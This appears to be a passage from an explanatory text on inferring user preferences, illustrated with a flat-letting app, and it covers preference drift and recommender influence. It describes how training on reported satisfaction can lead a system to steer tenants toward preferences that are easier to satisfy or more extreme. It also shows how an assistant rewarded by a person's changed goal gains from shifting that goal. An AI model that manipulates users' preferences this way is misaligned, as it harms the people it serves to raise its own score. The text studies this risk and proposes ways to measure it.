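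The proposal still depends on generating the right candidate. If no candidate accounts for damp, they will all agree about a damp flat and the system will not ask about it. The number of possible directions is also unlimited, so the system must still rely on the prior or the language model's general knowledge to select the few worth asking about. Sometimes the user has no answer either, as in Armstrong's example of an elected leader who begins to act like a dictator. The reply then creates a preference instead of reporting one, and asking differently might have created a different preference.

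### Preferences that change

Even a perfect utility function goes out of date as the user's preferences change. A common remedy is to give old answers less weight. If the tenant answers one question a month and each answer loses a tenth of its weight every month, the estimate is based on the equivalent of ten answers. If each loses half, it is based on the equivalent of two, so the system adapts quickly but one mistaken answer can distort the estimate. Setting this rate well requires some idea of how fast people's preferences change. After a sudden change, such as starting to work from home, the system should ask the tenant a question, because a fixed rate discounts old answers too slowly just after the change and too fast the rest of the time.

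Forgetting treats the change as something that happens to the user. A system that picks what people see can also cause it. Suppose a letting app shows mostly cheap flats to a tenant whose weight on cheapness, w, is 0.5, and after some months w has risen to 0.8:

| Flat | Utility by the original preferences (w = 0.5) | Utility by the later preferences (w = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 |

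Moving the tenant from B to A was a small loss by the tenant's original preferences but a large gain by the later ones. If the app's developer measures success by how satisfied tenants say they are at the end, training will favour changing their preferences in this way, whether or not anyone intended it. It will also favour pushing those preferences to extremes, because the highest utility that any of the three flats can provide is 0.95, from flat C to a tenant who cares only about closeness.

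Comparing a person's earlier utility of 0.60 with a later one of 0.76 assumes that both are on the same scale. But a person's earlier and later utilities do not share a unit, just as two people's utilities do not. Comparing satisfaction ratings over time relies on the same assumption, and a 4 out of 5 this year may not mean what it meant last year.

Assistance games have this problem too. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistant gains nothing by deceiving the person, but their argument holds only if the person's goal is fixed. If the assistant's actions can change the goal, and the assistant is rewarded according to the new one, it can gain by steering the person towards a goal that is easier to satisfy.

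Scoring everything by the original preferences removes this incentive, but it also counts welcome changes as losses. A tenant who comes to enjoy cycling to work should be able to want a different flat. It could help to ask tenants beforehand about their preferences about their own preferences. Someone might be glad to become fonder of cycling but object to becoming obsessed with rent. Asking afterwards is less reliable, since the influence may have changed that answer too, as it may have for the participants in Blair and colleagues' study who redefined "respectful".

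The developer can at least measure the influence by having the app show an unsorted list of flats to some tenants, chosen at random. Any lasting difference between their preferences and those of other users then comes from the sorting. The comparison should cover the spread of w as well as its average, because an app that pushed half its users towards cheap flats and the other half towards near ones could leave the average unchanged.
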